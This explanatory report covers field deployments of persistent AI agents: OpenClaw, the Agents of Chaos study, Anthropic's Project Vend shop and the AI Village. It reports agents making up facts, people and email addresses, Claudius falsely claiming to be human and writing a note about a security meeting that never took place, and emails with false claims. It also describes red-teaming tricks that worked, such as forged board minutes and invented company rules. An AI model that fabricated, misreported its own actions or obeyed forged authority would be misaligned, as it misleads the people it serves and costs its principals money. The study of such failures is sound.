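# Short Staged Field Deployments of Persistent AI Agents as a Research Method

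## What a staged field deployment is

A staged field deployment is a study in which researchers run an AI agent among real people, accounts or money for a limited time to see what it does. These persistent agents are language models that run as lasting services, with tools and a memory that carries over between sessions. A deployment has four stages (setup, operation, upgrade and shutdown), and the team's choices at each stage affect the results. Since 2025, researchers have placed such agents in offices, chat servers, shops and communities, usually for weeks at a time. In Anthropic's Project Vend, for instance, a model ran a small shop in an office.

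An agent's principal is the person it acts for; some studies use the term "owner". An outsider is someone the deployment affects who never agreed to take part, such as a stranger who receives an email from the agent.

### The parts of a persistent agent

A language model takes in text and produces text, and by itself it keeps nothing between calls. An agent's persistence comes from its scaffold, the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory files and schedules. One example is OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that people can run on their own machines. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues used OpenClaw in February 2026 to run six agents for a two-week study. Four agents ran on the open-weights model Kimi K2.5 and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own virtual machine and 20 gigabytes of persistent storage.

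That storage holds several plain text files. Some contain the agent's persona, its operating instructions, its conventions for using tools and a profile of its principal. OpenClaw inserts these into the model's context (the text the model reads before it produces anything) on every turn. Other files hold the agent's memory, with one file for long-term facts and decisions and a dated file of running notes for each day. The agent can edit all of these files, including its own instructions.

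The agent receives messages through communication channels, in this case email and the chat service Discord. The scaffold also has scheduled wake-ups, so the model can run when nobody has written to it. A "heartbeat" starts a turn every 30 minutes by default and directs the model to a checklist. If nothing needs attention, the model returns a fixed reply that the scaffold suppresses. A "cron job" starts a turn at a set time, for example for a morning briefing.

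These mechanisms let a persistent agent act unprompted, but they do not guarantee that it will. Shapira and colleagues were surprised to find that their agents rarely used the wake-ups unless the owner directed them to, and readily asked for detailed instructions instead. Humans initiated most of what the agents did.

### One message through the cycle

Suppose that on Tuesday a colleague of the principal messages the agent on the chat server, asking it to email her the week's meeting notes every Friday and never to copy in the whole team. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* breaks the handling of such a message into intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, reply and persistence.

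When the message arrives, the scaffold identifies which session it belongs to and holds it until any turn still running in that session finishes, so that two turns cannot overwrite each other's records. The scaffold then assembles the context from its base prompt, descriptions of the agent's skills, the workspace files and the conversation so far. The model reads this context and produces text, which may include a tool call (a structured request such as "create a job for Friday at four"). The scaffold checks the request against the tool's specification, runs the tool and returns the result to the model. The model may then call another tool, for example to add a line to a memory file. When the model has no more calls to make, the scaffold delivers the reply and saves the transcript.

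By Friday the conversation may have dropped out of the context. The model's weights (the numbers set in training) haven't changed since Tuesday, and OpenClaw's *Memory overview* states that the model has no hidden state and remembers only what is saved to disk. If the agent saved the Friday job but not the restriction, it may well send the notes to the whole team. If it saved both, the restriction returns as text in the same context as the principal's instructions and can steer the model much as an instruction would.

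Path dependence is the effect of an agent's earlier history, stored in its memory, on what it does later. Two agents with the same model and scaffold can start out identical and behave differently after a week because different people wrote to them. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guidance document from Australia's Gradient Institute, warns that agents may behave completely differently after several rounds of interaction, and that testing with single prompts cannot feasibly reveal this.

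An agent that lacks the relevant history can repeat work it has already done. In a small failure reported in *Agents of Chaos*, the researchers told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it kept answering messages it had already answered because the instruction gave it no stopping condition. They first had the agent devise its own way of tracking past replies, and eventually restricted it to unread mail. The repair took several days.

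Stored history also has gaps. When a conversation grows too long, OpenClaw prompts the agent to save anything important, then compresses the conversation. Whatever the agent doesn't save may survive only in compressed form. In the version that Shapira and colleagues describe, the long-term memory file entered the context only in private sessions, so an agent could have a fact available when talking to its owner but not in a group channel. Whether the agent read its daily notes seems to have depended on a template that told it to. The researchers found memory across sessions "fairly unreliable" in practice, so a claim about what an agent "learned" during a deployment should be checked against what its files held and whether the scaffold loaded them.

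### What each stage is for

During setup, the team picks a model and a scaffold, writes the instruction files, opens accounts and decides what the agent may access. This can take far more human work than is apparent from the finished system. In *Agents of Chaos*, the agent called Ash could not register for an email account by itself. The researchers chose a provider with it, helped complete the registration, found that the provider's website did not work with Ash's browser tool, and finally got email working through command-line programs with help from Cursor, a separate AI coding assistant. Anyone who reads only that Ash "had email" will overestimate what Ash could do.

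During operation, the researchers observe the agent as it works or as people red-team it, which means deliberately trying to make it fail in order to find its weaknesses. Shapira and colleagues began with a harmless task, giving the agents only the names of lab members and telling them to send each one a greeting, and then invited twenty researchers to attack the agents. An intervention is any act by the research team that changes what an agent does during the run, such as restarting a stalled job or pointing the agent to the correct address. Interventions are hard to avoid when outsiders are at risk, but if the log omits them, the team's work will look like the agent's.

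An upgrade is a change of model, scaffold or instructions while the deployment is running. It may be a planned comparison or a repair. In *Agents of Chaos*, scheduled jobs often failed to run until a new version of OpenClaw fixed them on 10 February. Reid and colleagues argue that anyone who rewords a prompt or adds a tool is in effect testing a different agent. By that standard, a deployment with one upgrade partway through is two studies, and the agent in the second starts with memories from the first.

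Shutdown ends the exposure of everyone involved. The team stops the service, withdraws the agent's access to accounts and money, and saves the logs and memory files as they are for analysis. It also has to deal with any outstanding promises the agent made, such as the notes that the colleague in the example above still expects on Friday.

### Benchmarks, simulations and product launches

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Scores are comparable because every model attempts the same tasks, but a bounded task leaves little room for weeks of accumulated history. *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (Alzahrani, 2026) argues that several well-known benchmarks, including SWE-bench (software repairs) and GAIA (tasks for general assistants), are informative about capability but do not directly measure whether a persistent agent improves a researcher's work over months.

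A simulation puts real agents in a virtual world. Researchers can run it many times from the same starting conditions and change one thing at a time, which they can't do with an actual office or shop. Reid and colleagues call simulation the workhorse of testing before deployment, but warn that it misleads because it covers short time spans, gives agents too few tools, and uses much tidier inputs than those of the real world. To correct for this, they propose multiplying the failure rate in simulation, *p*, by a safety factor, *n*, to get the rate to assume in deployment. The less one trusts the simulation, the larger *n* should be. With a factor of five, a 2% failure rate in simulation becomes an assumed 10% in deployment. The choice of *n* is a judgement, and a field deployment is one of the few ways to find out whether it was large enough.

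A product launch, like a field deployment, has real users and real consequences, but it lacks a planned end and a research question. A company launches a product hoping that people will keep using it. The boundary isn't always clear. Alzahrani, a physician-scientist, used a persistent agent in his own work for 115 days in 2026 and then analysed the logs. He was the user, designer, data source and analyst, and had no baseline for comparison, as he acknowledges. The agent was persistent and the work was real, but the study is closer to a well-documented record of use than to a staged deployment.

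### The ladder of testing

Reid and colleagues arrange the kinds of test in a sequence that exposes people to possible harm by degrees:

1. simulations and probing, where simplified scenarios give first clues about how agents behave;
2. sandboxed testing, under realistic constraints but in isolation or in a calibrated copy of the environment;
3. pilot programs, in the real world at limited scale, with extra safety controls and more human oversight;
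4. full deployment with monitoring for known failures and some route by which unknown ones can come to light.

Each step should confirm what the previous one found, and a discrepancy is a reason to stop and investigate before going on. This advice is for organisations that control all the agents involved. The document reports no trial of the ladder, so the case for it rests on the argument that failures do less harm when they are found while still contained and reversible.

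Field deployments mostly resemble pilots. In a footnote that deserves more prominence, the authors warn that a pilot may involve closer human oversight than the organisation intends for full deployment, which can hide coordination problems that emerge once people step back. For example, *Agents of Chaos* reports that before the upgrade of 10 February, most actions that looked autonomous involved at least some human help, such as someone noticing a failure, restarting a job or messaging the agent to check its email. An observer who counted answered emails would have overestimated how dependable those agents were.

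The same study also fits the ladder badly. Shapira and colleagues removed some safety controls, whereas a pilot adds them. Their agents had unrestricted command-line access, in some cases with administrator rights, and talked to many people despite OpenClaw's security guidance against multi-user settings. Yet the agents ran on isolated machines, as in a sandbox. Research deployments can mix the steps like this because their purpose is to find failures, and a system with every control in place might show fewer.

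### Museum robots, and how to count exposure

In the 1990s, roboticists were already running autonomous machines among the public for days or weeks at a time. The tour-guide robot Rhino spent six days in the Deutsches Museum Bonn in 1997. *The Interactive Museum Tour-Guide Robot* (Burgard, Cremers and colleagues, 1998) reports 47 hours of operation, more than 2,000 visitors, 18.6 kilometres travelled, 99.75% of some 2,400 requests met, and six collisions, all at low speed and without damage. It attributes only one collision to software. The others came from hardware failures, usually because the team had not changed the batteries in time, and from omissions in a hand-made map, which the team corrected during the run. Visitors also red-teamed the robot informally by trying to lure it into areas with hazards such as staircases. Its successor, Minerva, spent two weeks in a Smithsonian museum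 in 1998, among thousands of people, and travelled more than 44 kilometres (Thrun, Beetz and colleagues, 2000, *Probabilistic Algorithms and the Interactive Museum Tour-Guide Robot Minerva*). Unlike today's persistent agents, which keep their notes until something deletes them, Rhino reset its map to the original each time it reached an exhibit, so that it would not permanently avoid a route after finding a passage blocked.

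Each of Rhino's collisions, on its own, is an existence proof, meaning that it shows a behaviour can occur but not how often. Shapira and colleagues base their method on this reasoning. They argue that one concrete counterexample is enough to demonstrate a vulnerability, while a claim of robustness needs extensive evidence. They did not set out to estimate failure rates.

Calculating a rate requires a measure of exposure, such as agent-hours, the number of agents multiplied by the hours each was active. Rhino was a single machine that ran for 47 hours and had six collisions, or roughly one every eight agent-hours, though this figure is uncertain because there were so few collisions. For software agents, even the number of active hours is debatable. Alzahrani estimated his system's active time by adding up the gaps between logged events, capping each gap at 30 minutes, which gave 579.7 hours.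 Raising the cap to 60 minutes gave 674.1 hours, 16% more, and counting all calendar time would give 2,760. If a scaffold logs a heartbeat every half hour, the 30-minute cap will count an idle agent as continuously active.

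## An AI shopkeeper in an office: Project Vend

A shop's profit or loss over a month is a plainer measure of how well an agent did its work than its hours of activity. In the first phase of Project Vend, in the spring of 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Andon Labs had already published Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a language model runs a vending business, and the two companies wanted to see how the simulated results would carry over to a physical shop.

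Anthropic sells the model and Andon Labs develops businesses for agents to run, so both companies have a stake in the outcome. Most of the figures below come from their own reports, which contain summary charts and anecdotes rather than sales records.

### The shop and the people behind it

The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the report on the first phase, reproduces part of the agent's instructions. They told the agent, nicknamed Claudius, that it owned a vending machine, should make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. They also covered details such as how many items fit in a slot (about ten) and whom to email for physical work. Andon Labs charged the agent an hourly fee for labour but answered its questions for free.

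The agent chose the stock, set the prices and decided when to reorder. It could search the web, write emails, change the checkout prices and talk to customers on the workplace chat service Slack. It also had tools for keeping notes, for example on balances and expected cash flow, because the shop's full history would not fit in the model's context.

People did all the physical work, and Andon Labs employees came to the office to restock the shop. They also posed as the wholesaler without telling the agent, whose email tool could not send real emails. Phase one was therefore somewhere between a sandbox and a pilot, because the customers and their money were real but the supply side was partly staged. No outside supplier could cheat the agent or suffer from its mistakes.

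### A month of losses

Over the month, the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to a little under $800. The steepest drop began when an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others made similar requests. The agent bought many metal cubes and priced them below cost because it quoted prices without checking what it had paid.

Anthropic lists several other mistakes. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. The six cans cost $15 online, but the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It raised a price in response to demand just once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero even after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge next to it had the same drink for free. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

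Customers also talked the agent into issuing discount codes, and others then used those codes to bargain down prices it had already quoted. An employee asked why it gave staff 25% off when nearly all its customers were staff. The agent agreed that this was a problem and announced that it would drop the codes, but within days it was offering them again. Anthropic names learning and memory as substantial difficulties in this phase, but does not report whether the agent had saved its new policy in its notes, so it's hard to tell whether it forgot the policy or gave in to the next customer who asked.

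The agent did some things competently. It quickly found two suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk, took up a suggestion to accept pre-orders, and refused requests for sensitive items and for instructions on making harmful substances. In a rare outside description of the shop, quoted by Futurism, Gideon Lewis-Kraus of *The New Yorker* reported finding Japanese cider and a mouldering bag of potatoes in the fridge.

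### The agent that claimed to be a person

On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, the agent referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, the agent's replies became irritable, and it threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it wrote that it had signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's home address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes, the agent tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team.

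The episode ended after the agent noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes then described a meeting with security that never took place, in which it was told that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was human. It gave this explanation to staff and went back to running the shop. Anthropic does not know what caused the behaviour or how the agent recovered. The false note may have helped it recover by giving the model a consistent story to continue from. The team's own deceptions may have contributed to the behaviour. For example, the agent's instructions said to use email, but its messages were going through Slack.

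This is an existence proof from a single run, and Anthropic declines to predict from it that future agents will have similar crises.

### What the team changed in phase two

Anthropic thought most of the business failures were fixable. It suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made the agent give in too easily, and that the agent lacked proper tools. It expected better instructions, software and models to help. The team later supplied all three and reported the results in *Project Vend: Phase two* (December 2025).

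The model changed first to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic did not train either model to run a shop, and it added no new defences against manipulation.

The new tools addressed specific mistakes from phase one. A customer relationship management system kept track of customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries. The inventory system now always displayed what each item had cost. A web browser let the agent check prices and delivery times on suppliers' sites, and payment links let it collect money before it ordered anything. The agent could also set itself reminders. It still could not pay for anything, so a person had to approve every purchase.

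The team also revised the agent's instructions to make it research prices and delivery times before quoting them. In phase one, it had tended to answer requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. After the change, prices went up and waits got longer, but the quotes were more realistic.

Two more agents joined the business. "Seymour Cash" was the CEO, whose job was to pressure the shopkeeper to perform. It set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and the shopkeeper reported to it in a separate Slack channel. "Clothius" designed and ordered custom merchandise, mostly clothing, though its bestseller was a branded stress ball. Andon Labs later bought a laser etching machine to engrave tungsten cubes itself, which made it much easier to sell some of them at a profit.

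Finally, the business expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to Anthropic's offices in New York and London.

### Fewer discounts, more refunds

As phase two went on, weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. The Decoder, a technology news site, called the shop "now profitable". Anthropic was more guarded, joking that the business was expanding abroad before it could reliably make a profit on even its most popular items.

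The report's figures for the CEO agent are mixed. After its introduction, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But store credits doubled, and refunds, which give up the full price rather than part of it as a discount does, tripled. The CEO turned down more than a hundred of the shopkeeper's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many, which implies more than 800 approvals, or roughly 89% of the requests it ruled on.

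Anthropic does not give the numbers needed to tell whether the shop saved money on discounts and refunds after the CEO arrived. If, to use invented figures, the shop had previously given 100 discounts a month worth $3 each and ten refunds worth $15 each, the monthly cost would have been $450. With discounts down 80% and refunds tripled, it would rise to $510. If the shop had started with only two refunds a month, the cost would instead fall from $330 to $150. Anthropic concludes that the business may have started to make money in spite of the CEO.

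The CEO's other work gives little reason to disagree. The two agents sometimes sent each other messages all night, drifting from business to talk of "eternal transcendence", until the team changed the prompts. In one message the CEO gave a quarterly target of $15,000 and revenue so far of $2,649.20, then put the shortfall at $12,287.25, about $64 too low. When an engineer proposed agreeing now on a price for a large purchase of onions in January, both agents were ready to go ahead. A colleague had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans this kind of contract.

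Anthropic says the CEO judged poorly because it ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and so had the same blind spots. This seems likely, though the company reports no trial of a CEO built on a different model. It's also possible that any CEO whose only information came from the shopkeeper would have approved too much.

The team had to step in after some failures. During a vote on the CEO agent's name, a staff member persuaded the shopkeeper, without evidence, that a whole part of the organisation had backed one suggestion. The shopkeeper eventually announced that an employee, Mihir, was the actual chief executive, and the project's overseers had to return the post to Seymour Cash.

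### Seven changes and one profit curve

Anthropic counts the forced procedures among the changes that helped most. It also considers the merchandise agent a success, partly because the two selling agents had clearly separate roles, and thinks the CEO did little good. These are reasonable impressions from people who watched the shop every day. But Anthropic also says that the phases were not clearly separated, because the team kept changing the system, and that staff had begun to tire of pressing the agent for deals. The agents and their customers were therefore changing at the same time.

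| What changed | How it could have raised profits | Why the profit curve can't isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Better judgement about prices and requests | New tools and instructions came in during the same phase |
| Tools | Fewer sales below cost | The agent also had new instructions to use them |
| Procedures | Higher and more realistic quotes | The checks relied on the new research tools |
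| CEO agent | Fewer discounts and free items | Refunds and credits rose, and better prompts also cut discounts |
| Merchandise agent | Custom products with decent margins | The range of goods changed along with the seller |
| New sites | More customers | The published curve combines all locations |
| Customers | Less pressure for discounts | Staff lost interest while the team was improving the agents |

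Comparing profits before and after yields one number, but the table lists seven changes that may have contributed to it. Seven changes that can each be present or absent make 128 combinations, and the shop ran under only a handful of them. Some changes probably also depended on each other. For example, an instruction to check costs before quoting a price helps an agent much more if it can see what it paid.

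The evidence is more direct for some changes than for others. The claim about procedures has some support beyond the profit curve, because quotes rose and delivery estimates lengthened, as expected from the procedures. Product-level figures show that many of the merchandise agent's goods made money, but it is a guess that separating the roles was responsible, since nobody tried giving one agent both jobs with the same tools. Changing one thing at a time, or keeping an unaltered shop running for comparison, would have helped settle such questions.

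Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* dates from the middle of phase two. By 28 August the company had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with six different models, more than 500 users and over $14,000 in total sales. None of its agents had made a meaningful profit. One deployment had a CEO agent above two operations agents that had worked together for months, which sounds very much like Anthropic's shop. If it was, adding a CEO and a merchandise agent had not been enough to make the shop profitable, and the better weeks came later. That would fit Anthropic's doubts about the CEO. It wouldn't show which later change improved the results, because the switch to Sonnet 4.5 probably also came after the report, whose examples involving Claude all use Sonnet 4.

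The table omits the influence of Andon Labs' staff. In the same report, the company says its agents had failed to make money "despite regular intervention" by its staff. It found that reminding an agent of its profit goal worked well against customers' demands, and both employees and well-meaning customers gave such reminders. Neither company has published a count of the employees' reminders, each of which was an intervention.

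People also prevented the most expensive mistakes. An agent running on Sonnet 4 announced a "happy hour" at which everything cost a dollar, and accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck. It sold one customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. It estimated that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,345, against $40 in revenue. It then asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders. Another agent agreed to sell MacBooks for $5 each to people who had copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile, but no order went through, because a person still had to approve purchases. Andon Labs anonymised its examples, so these may not have happened at Anthropic. But where people approve every purchase, the profit figures reflect the supervisors' decisions as well as the agents'.

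### Journalists as customers

After many months, Anthropic noticed that its staff had got used to the shop and were attacking it less often. To find people who would try harder, the company installed a machine in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom for three weeks from mid-November 2025. Joanna Stern, the journalist who hosted it, described the experience in an article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima.

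The machine was a cabinet with a touchscreen and an attached fridge. It had no locks or sensors, so Stern received the goods, stocked the shelves and logged the inventory. According to a Hebrew version of her article in the Israeli newspaper Globes, a person had to approve orders at first, and the agent could later make single purchases of up to $80 from a starting budget of $1,000.

The journalists began with the version from phase one, running on Sonnet 3.7. The agent followed its rules while only a handful of colleagues were in the Slack channel, but then the channel opened to nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, exchanged more than 140 messages with the agent to convince it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a free-for-all that was supposed to last a day. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, cited an invented company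 rule and told it to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. Around the same time it approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. The PlayStation, which the paper returned, costs far more than $80, so a person had presumably approved the order. By then the shop was more than $1,000 in the red.

After a week Anthropic switched to the phase-two version, with Sonnet 4.5 and the CEO agent. At first this version refused to cut prices. Long then produced a forged document stating that the business was a public-benefit corporation with a duty to provide fun, along with board minutes suspending the CEO's authority and all sales for profit. The shopkeeper passed these to the CEO, which accepted them after some discussion, and everything was free again.

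In effect, Anthropic had kept the two designs roughly the same and changed the customers. In its own office, the first design lost about $200 in a month, and the second mostly avoided weekly losses. In the newsroom, both ended up giving their stock away. This suggests that the improvement in phase two depended heavily on customers who were mostly willing to pay or had tired of trying to get things for free. Anthropic had similarly reported that the agent had become far better at dealing with good-faith customers but was still easy for determined testers to exploit.

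The comparison is rough because the journalists had practised on the first version before they met the second, they had a story to write, and each version ran for only a week or two. The cleanest contrast comes from the first week, when the agent's behaviour changed as its audience grew from a few people to nearly 70, with no reported change of model or scaffold. But more customers also meant more text. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent may have lost track of its goals because its context filled up, and the newsroom trial can't separate that from social pressure. In To Vima's version of the article, Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's red team, says that the model had fewer guardrails than the models Claude's ordinary users get, which makes it risky to generalise from the newsroom to Anthropic's products.

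The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, has an entry for the newsroom trial. It lists the newspaper and Andon Labs as both deployers of the system and parties harmed by it. The database's editors used the article's publication date as the incident date because the reporting does not specify when the losses began.

### The shop in 2026

Anthropic appears not to have published a report on a third phase or announced the shop's closure. The most recent news comes from Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson, quoted in *Fortune* (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Petersson said that after six months the machine was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring", and that he doubted humans could do much better now. He gave no figures, and his company's business depends on the claim. The article also says the original experiment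 had no human input, which both companies' 2025 reports contradict.

The same article describes a small test that provides some evidence. Before a conference, about 25 *Fortune* journalists asked an Andon Labs agent called Vendo to buy supplies for the attendees, and tried to make it fail. One forged a letter on hotel notepaper, naming senior colleagues and telling the agent to treat a request as official. Vendo rejected the letter, whereas the newsroom agents had given in to forged board papers. It did worse at routine work. Faced with dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and ordered everything in a rush the night before. The supplies arrived just in time. Lichtenberg does not name the model, so Vendo can't be treated as an upgraded version of the earlier shop.

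Andon Labs has since moved on to larger businesses, including a café in Sweden and Andon Market, a San Francisco shop with human employees. It has also used what it learned from the vending machines to make its simulation messier. In Vending-Bench 2, suppliers may try to overcharge the agent, deliver late or go out of business. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into an average of just over $8,000 across five runs, compared with just under $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In a newer test with competing machines, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times. Neither test measured whether the models would keep charging for snacks when dealing with 70 journalists.

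## A sequence of goals in public view: the AI Village

AI Digest, a charity that explains AI to a general audience, has run the AI Village on weekdays since April 2025, on a website where anyone can watch. Most agents stay for months, and the team gives them a new goal every one to four weeks, whereas Project Vend kept the same job and changed the agents. The Village's agents have raised money for charity, sold T-shirts, brought 23 people to a park for a story reading and run a survey that they intended as an experiment.

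According to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*, the idea came from the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who proposed giving 100 agents a computer each and streaming whatever they did. AI Digest started with four agents. Nearly all the figures below come from its own posts. Unlike Anthropic, AI Digest has no model to sell, but it depends on donations, and funny failures draw viewers. In *My pitch for the AI Village*, a supporter who gave $100,000 guessed that AI safety funders should give the project about $4 million a year.

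### How a goal runs

Each agent is a language model with its own Linux computer, internet access, a Google account for email and documents, and a group chat it shares with the other agents. *How the AI Village works* (Binksmith, 2026) describes a cycle much like OpenClaw's, except that the agent works mostly through a screen. After each click or keystroke, the server takes a screenshot and puts it in the next prompt.

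Every 40 actions, the scaffold prompts the agent to write down what to keep. The scaffold adds this note to the agent's memory and starts a new session without the rest of the context. When the memory grows too long, the agent has to condense it. The agent can also query another model, which has the full transcript, about events on past dates, but only if it notices that something is missing. Binksmith mentions agents that drop their Twitter account from their notes and never tweet again.

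A staff member sets each goal by posting a message in the chat and adding a reminder to the agents' standing instructions. Each goal has a start, an end and often a measurable result, such as dollars raised, so a project with no planned end becomes a series of short studies. The studies aren't independent, because the agents' memories and unfinished work carry over from one goal to the next. *The Best Lack All Conviction* recounts that in late November 2025, when the goal was to write a blog, an outside observer found the agents spending most of their time on a code repository left over from October's goal of reducing global poverty.

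### Growth during 2025

Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (2026) counts 16 goals and 19 models between April and December, with 20 to 80 hours for each goal. The agents ran for two hours each weekday at first, three hours from 18 July, and four from 22 October. There were four agents in the spring, seven in the summer, and ten or eleven by the end of the year.

AI Digest's public timeline lists "agent hours" for every goal, but these appear to be clock hours. A goal that ran three hours a day for five days is listed as 15, however many agents took part. With seven agents, the total would be 105 agent-hours.

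At first, any viewer could write to the agents in the group chat. People helped them past obstacles, sent them on errands and sometimes trolled them. AI Digest closed the chat to viewers partway through the merchandise contest that summer, reopened it for the holiday that followed, and closed it again by about the end of August. Binksmith explains that by then the models could act without viewers' help, and the team wanted to be confident that any strategy was the agents' own.

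### Two thousand dollars, with an audience

The first goal was to choose a charity and raise as much money as possible for it. The agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium, or $1,984 in all. Tekofsky says the agents ran for about two hours a day over 30 days. The timeline lists the same total raised but a run of 38 days and 66 hours, or about $30 per hour of running time.

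AI Digest replaced three of the four original models during the fundraiser: GPT-4o, which kept pausing itself; o1, which Reddit had suspended as a bot; and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed throughout, and it did most of the useful work, including setting up the first donation page, tweeting, holding a question-and-answer session and sending out a press release.

People helped the agents a good deal. Staff urged them to stop writing progress reports and do something else. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to thank donors by email, it made up an address, and a person had to explain why the message would never arrive. But viewers also took up the agents' time by asking for games, cat videos and maths tutoring in Spanish. AI Digest later concluded that most of the donations came from viewers, so the total reflects the size and mood of the audience as well as the agents' skill.

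### The contact list that never existed

For their next goal, the agents chose to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. OpenAI's o3 took charge of finding a venue and invented a budget and a phone. It also invented a mailing list of 93 people, which it then told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look up.

According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, Sonnet then took the message as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one with the number 93 in its name. All four agents spent the next four days trying to recover the missing contacts, and kept searching even after several people repeatedly told them that the list had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the helpdesk.

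Tekofsky puts the loss at more than eight hours per agent, or at least 32 agent-hours across the four agents. Eight hours is about a sixth of the 48 hours that AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025) gives for the whole goal.

According to AI Digest, this happened because o3 invented facts more often than the other agents, and they tended to accept what they read and save it to memory. Once saved, the claim came back in later sessions. It seemed better supported each time another agent repeated it, and the empty file added to that impression, even though the claim's only source was one message from o3. It's less clear why the corrections had so little effect. Some true information also failed to spread. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro emailed the other agents an image it had made for the event, and they ignored it. AI Digest says it is still exploring why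 some information spreads and some doesn't.

The event took place on 18 June in San Francisco's Dolores Park, with 23 people. Staff had told the agents to give up on venues and pick a park, and had provided someone to livestream the event. A volunteer, Larissa Schiavo, read out the story.

### A contest to sell merchandise

For the third goal, from 26 June to 16 July, four agents each opened an online shop on a service that prints T-shirts and other goods to order, and competed to make the most profit. A staff member checked the shops' accounts at the end and posted the results, which appear in AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025). These results differ sharply from those in AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, a summary written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that carries a warning about possible inaccuracies.

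| Agent | Profit | Revenue | Orders in the accounts | Orders in the model's summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | $126 | $564 | 24 | 40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $68 | $198 | 8 | 8 |
| o3 | $39 | $111 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $22 | $106 | 4 | 0 |

The agents had misread their order pages or failed to check them, and o3 believed it had sold nothing. The summary probably repeats their mistakes. AI Digest's timeline has a summary like this for each goal, so its details need checking against accounts or transcripts wherever they matter. Even Tekofsky's review is imprecise about what the agents made, giving $200 when the checked profits add up to $255 and the revenue to $979.

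The review also lists the contest among the agents' achievements while the chat was closed to people, though it says elsewhere that the chat closed partway through the contest. The customers were often viewers. According to the model's summary, viewers also solved the agents' CAPTCHAs (tests meant to keep bots out) and told Claude Opus 4 that it couldn't create its shop because the name was too long. Other viewers announced that squirrel merchandise was up 225%, and two agents began designing squirrel shirts.

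Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product. It kept clicking in the wrong place and recording the result in its memory as a software bug, and it eventually published an article titled "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help". Tekofsky suspects path dependence, since a memory full of bug reports would make the next misclick look like another bug. She asks whether a fresh copy of Gemini would have developed the same habit. The Village runs only one copy of each model, so there was no second copy to compare. A fair test would have given a second copy, with an empty memory, the same goal in the same week.

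### An experiment with no conditions

In September 2025, AI Digest asked six agents to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects. The agents chose to study how much people trust an AI's recommendations. According to AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, their design crossed three factors, two with three levels and one with two, for a total of 18 conditions. Each condition had five scenarios, so they needed 90 versions of the material. They calculated that they needed 126 participants, or seven per condition.

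Thirty-nine people answered the survey. It asked for the last digit of their birth year, which the agents had planned to use to assign them to conditions, but no agent built that step, so there were no groups to compare when Claude Opus 4.1 exported the responses. Tekofsky's review of the year calls this a missing control condition, which understates the problem because the survey had no experimental conditions either. Even if the assignment had worked, each condition would have had only about two people.

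Here too the agents had help. According to the same summary, a staff member told them after four days to stop documenting bugs and start on something they could do, then paid for a larger survey account when the free one stopped at ten responses. Tekofsky writes in *Research Robots* that the team stepped in because the agents were about to promise participants money, confidentiality and an ethics approval that they didn't have. Staff also reminded the agents that they could recruit through Twitter and email, which worked best. Tekofsky's later description of the recruitment as "almost fully autonomous" is generous, although the agents did choose the survey tool and write the recruitment messages themselves.

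### Three hundred emails

The goals for October and November were to reduce global poverty and to create a popular daily puzzle game. The agents built a tool that helps people find benefits they may qualify for, and a copy of a *New York Times* word game. Four Claude models then tried to promote both with about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. *What Do We Tell the Humans?* (Tekofsky, 2025) documents false claims in most of the emails. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen messages reached anyone.

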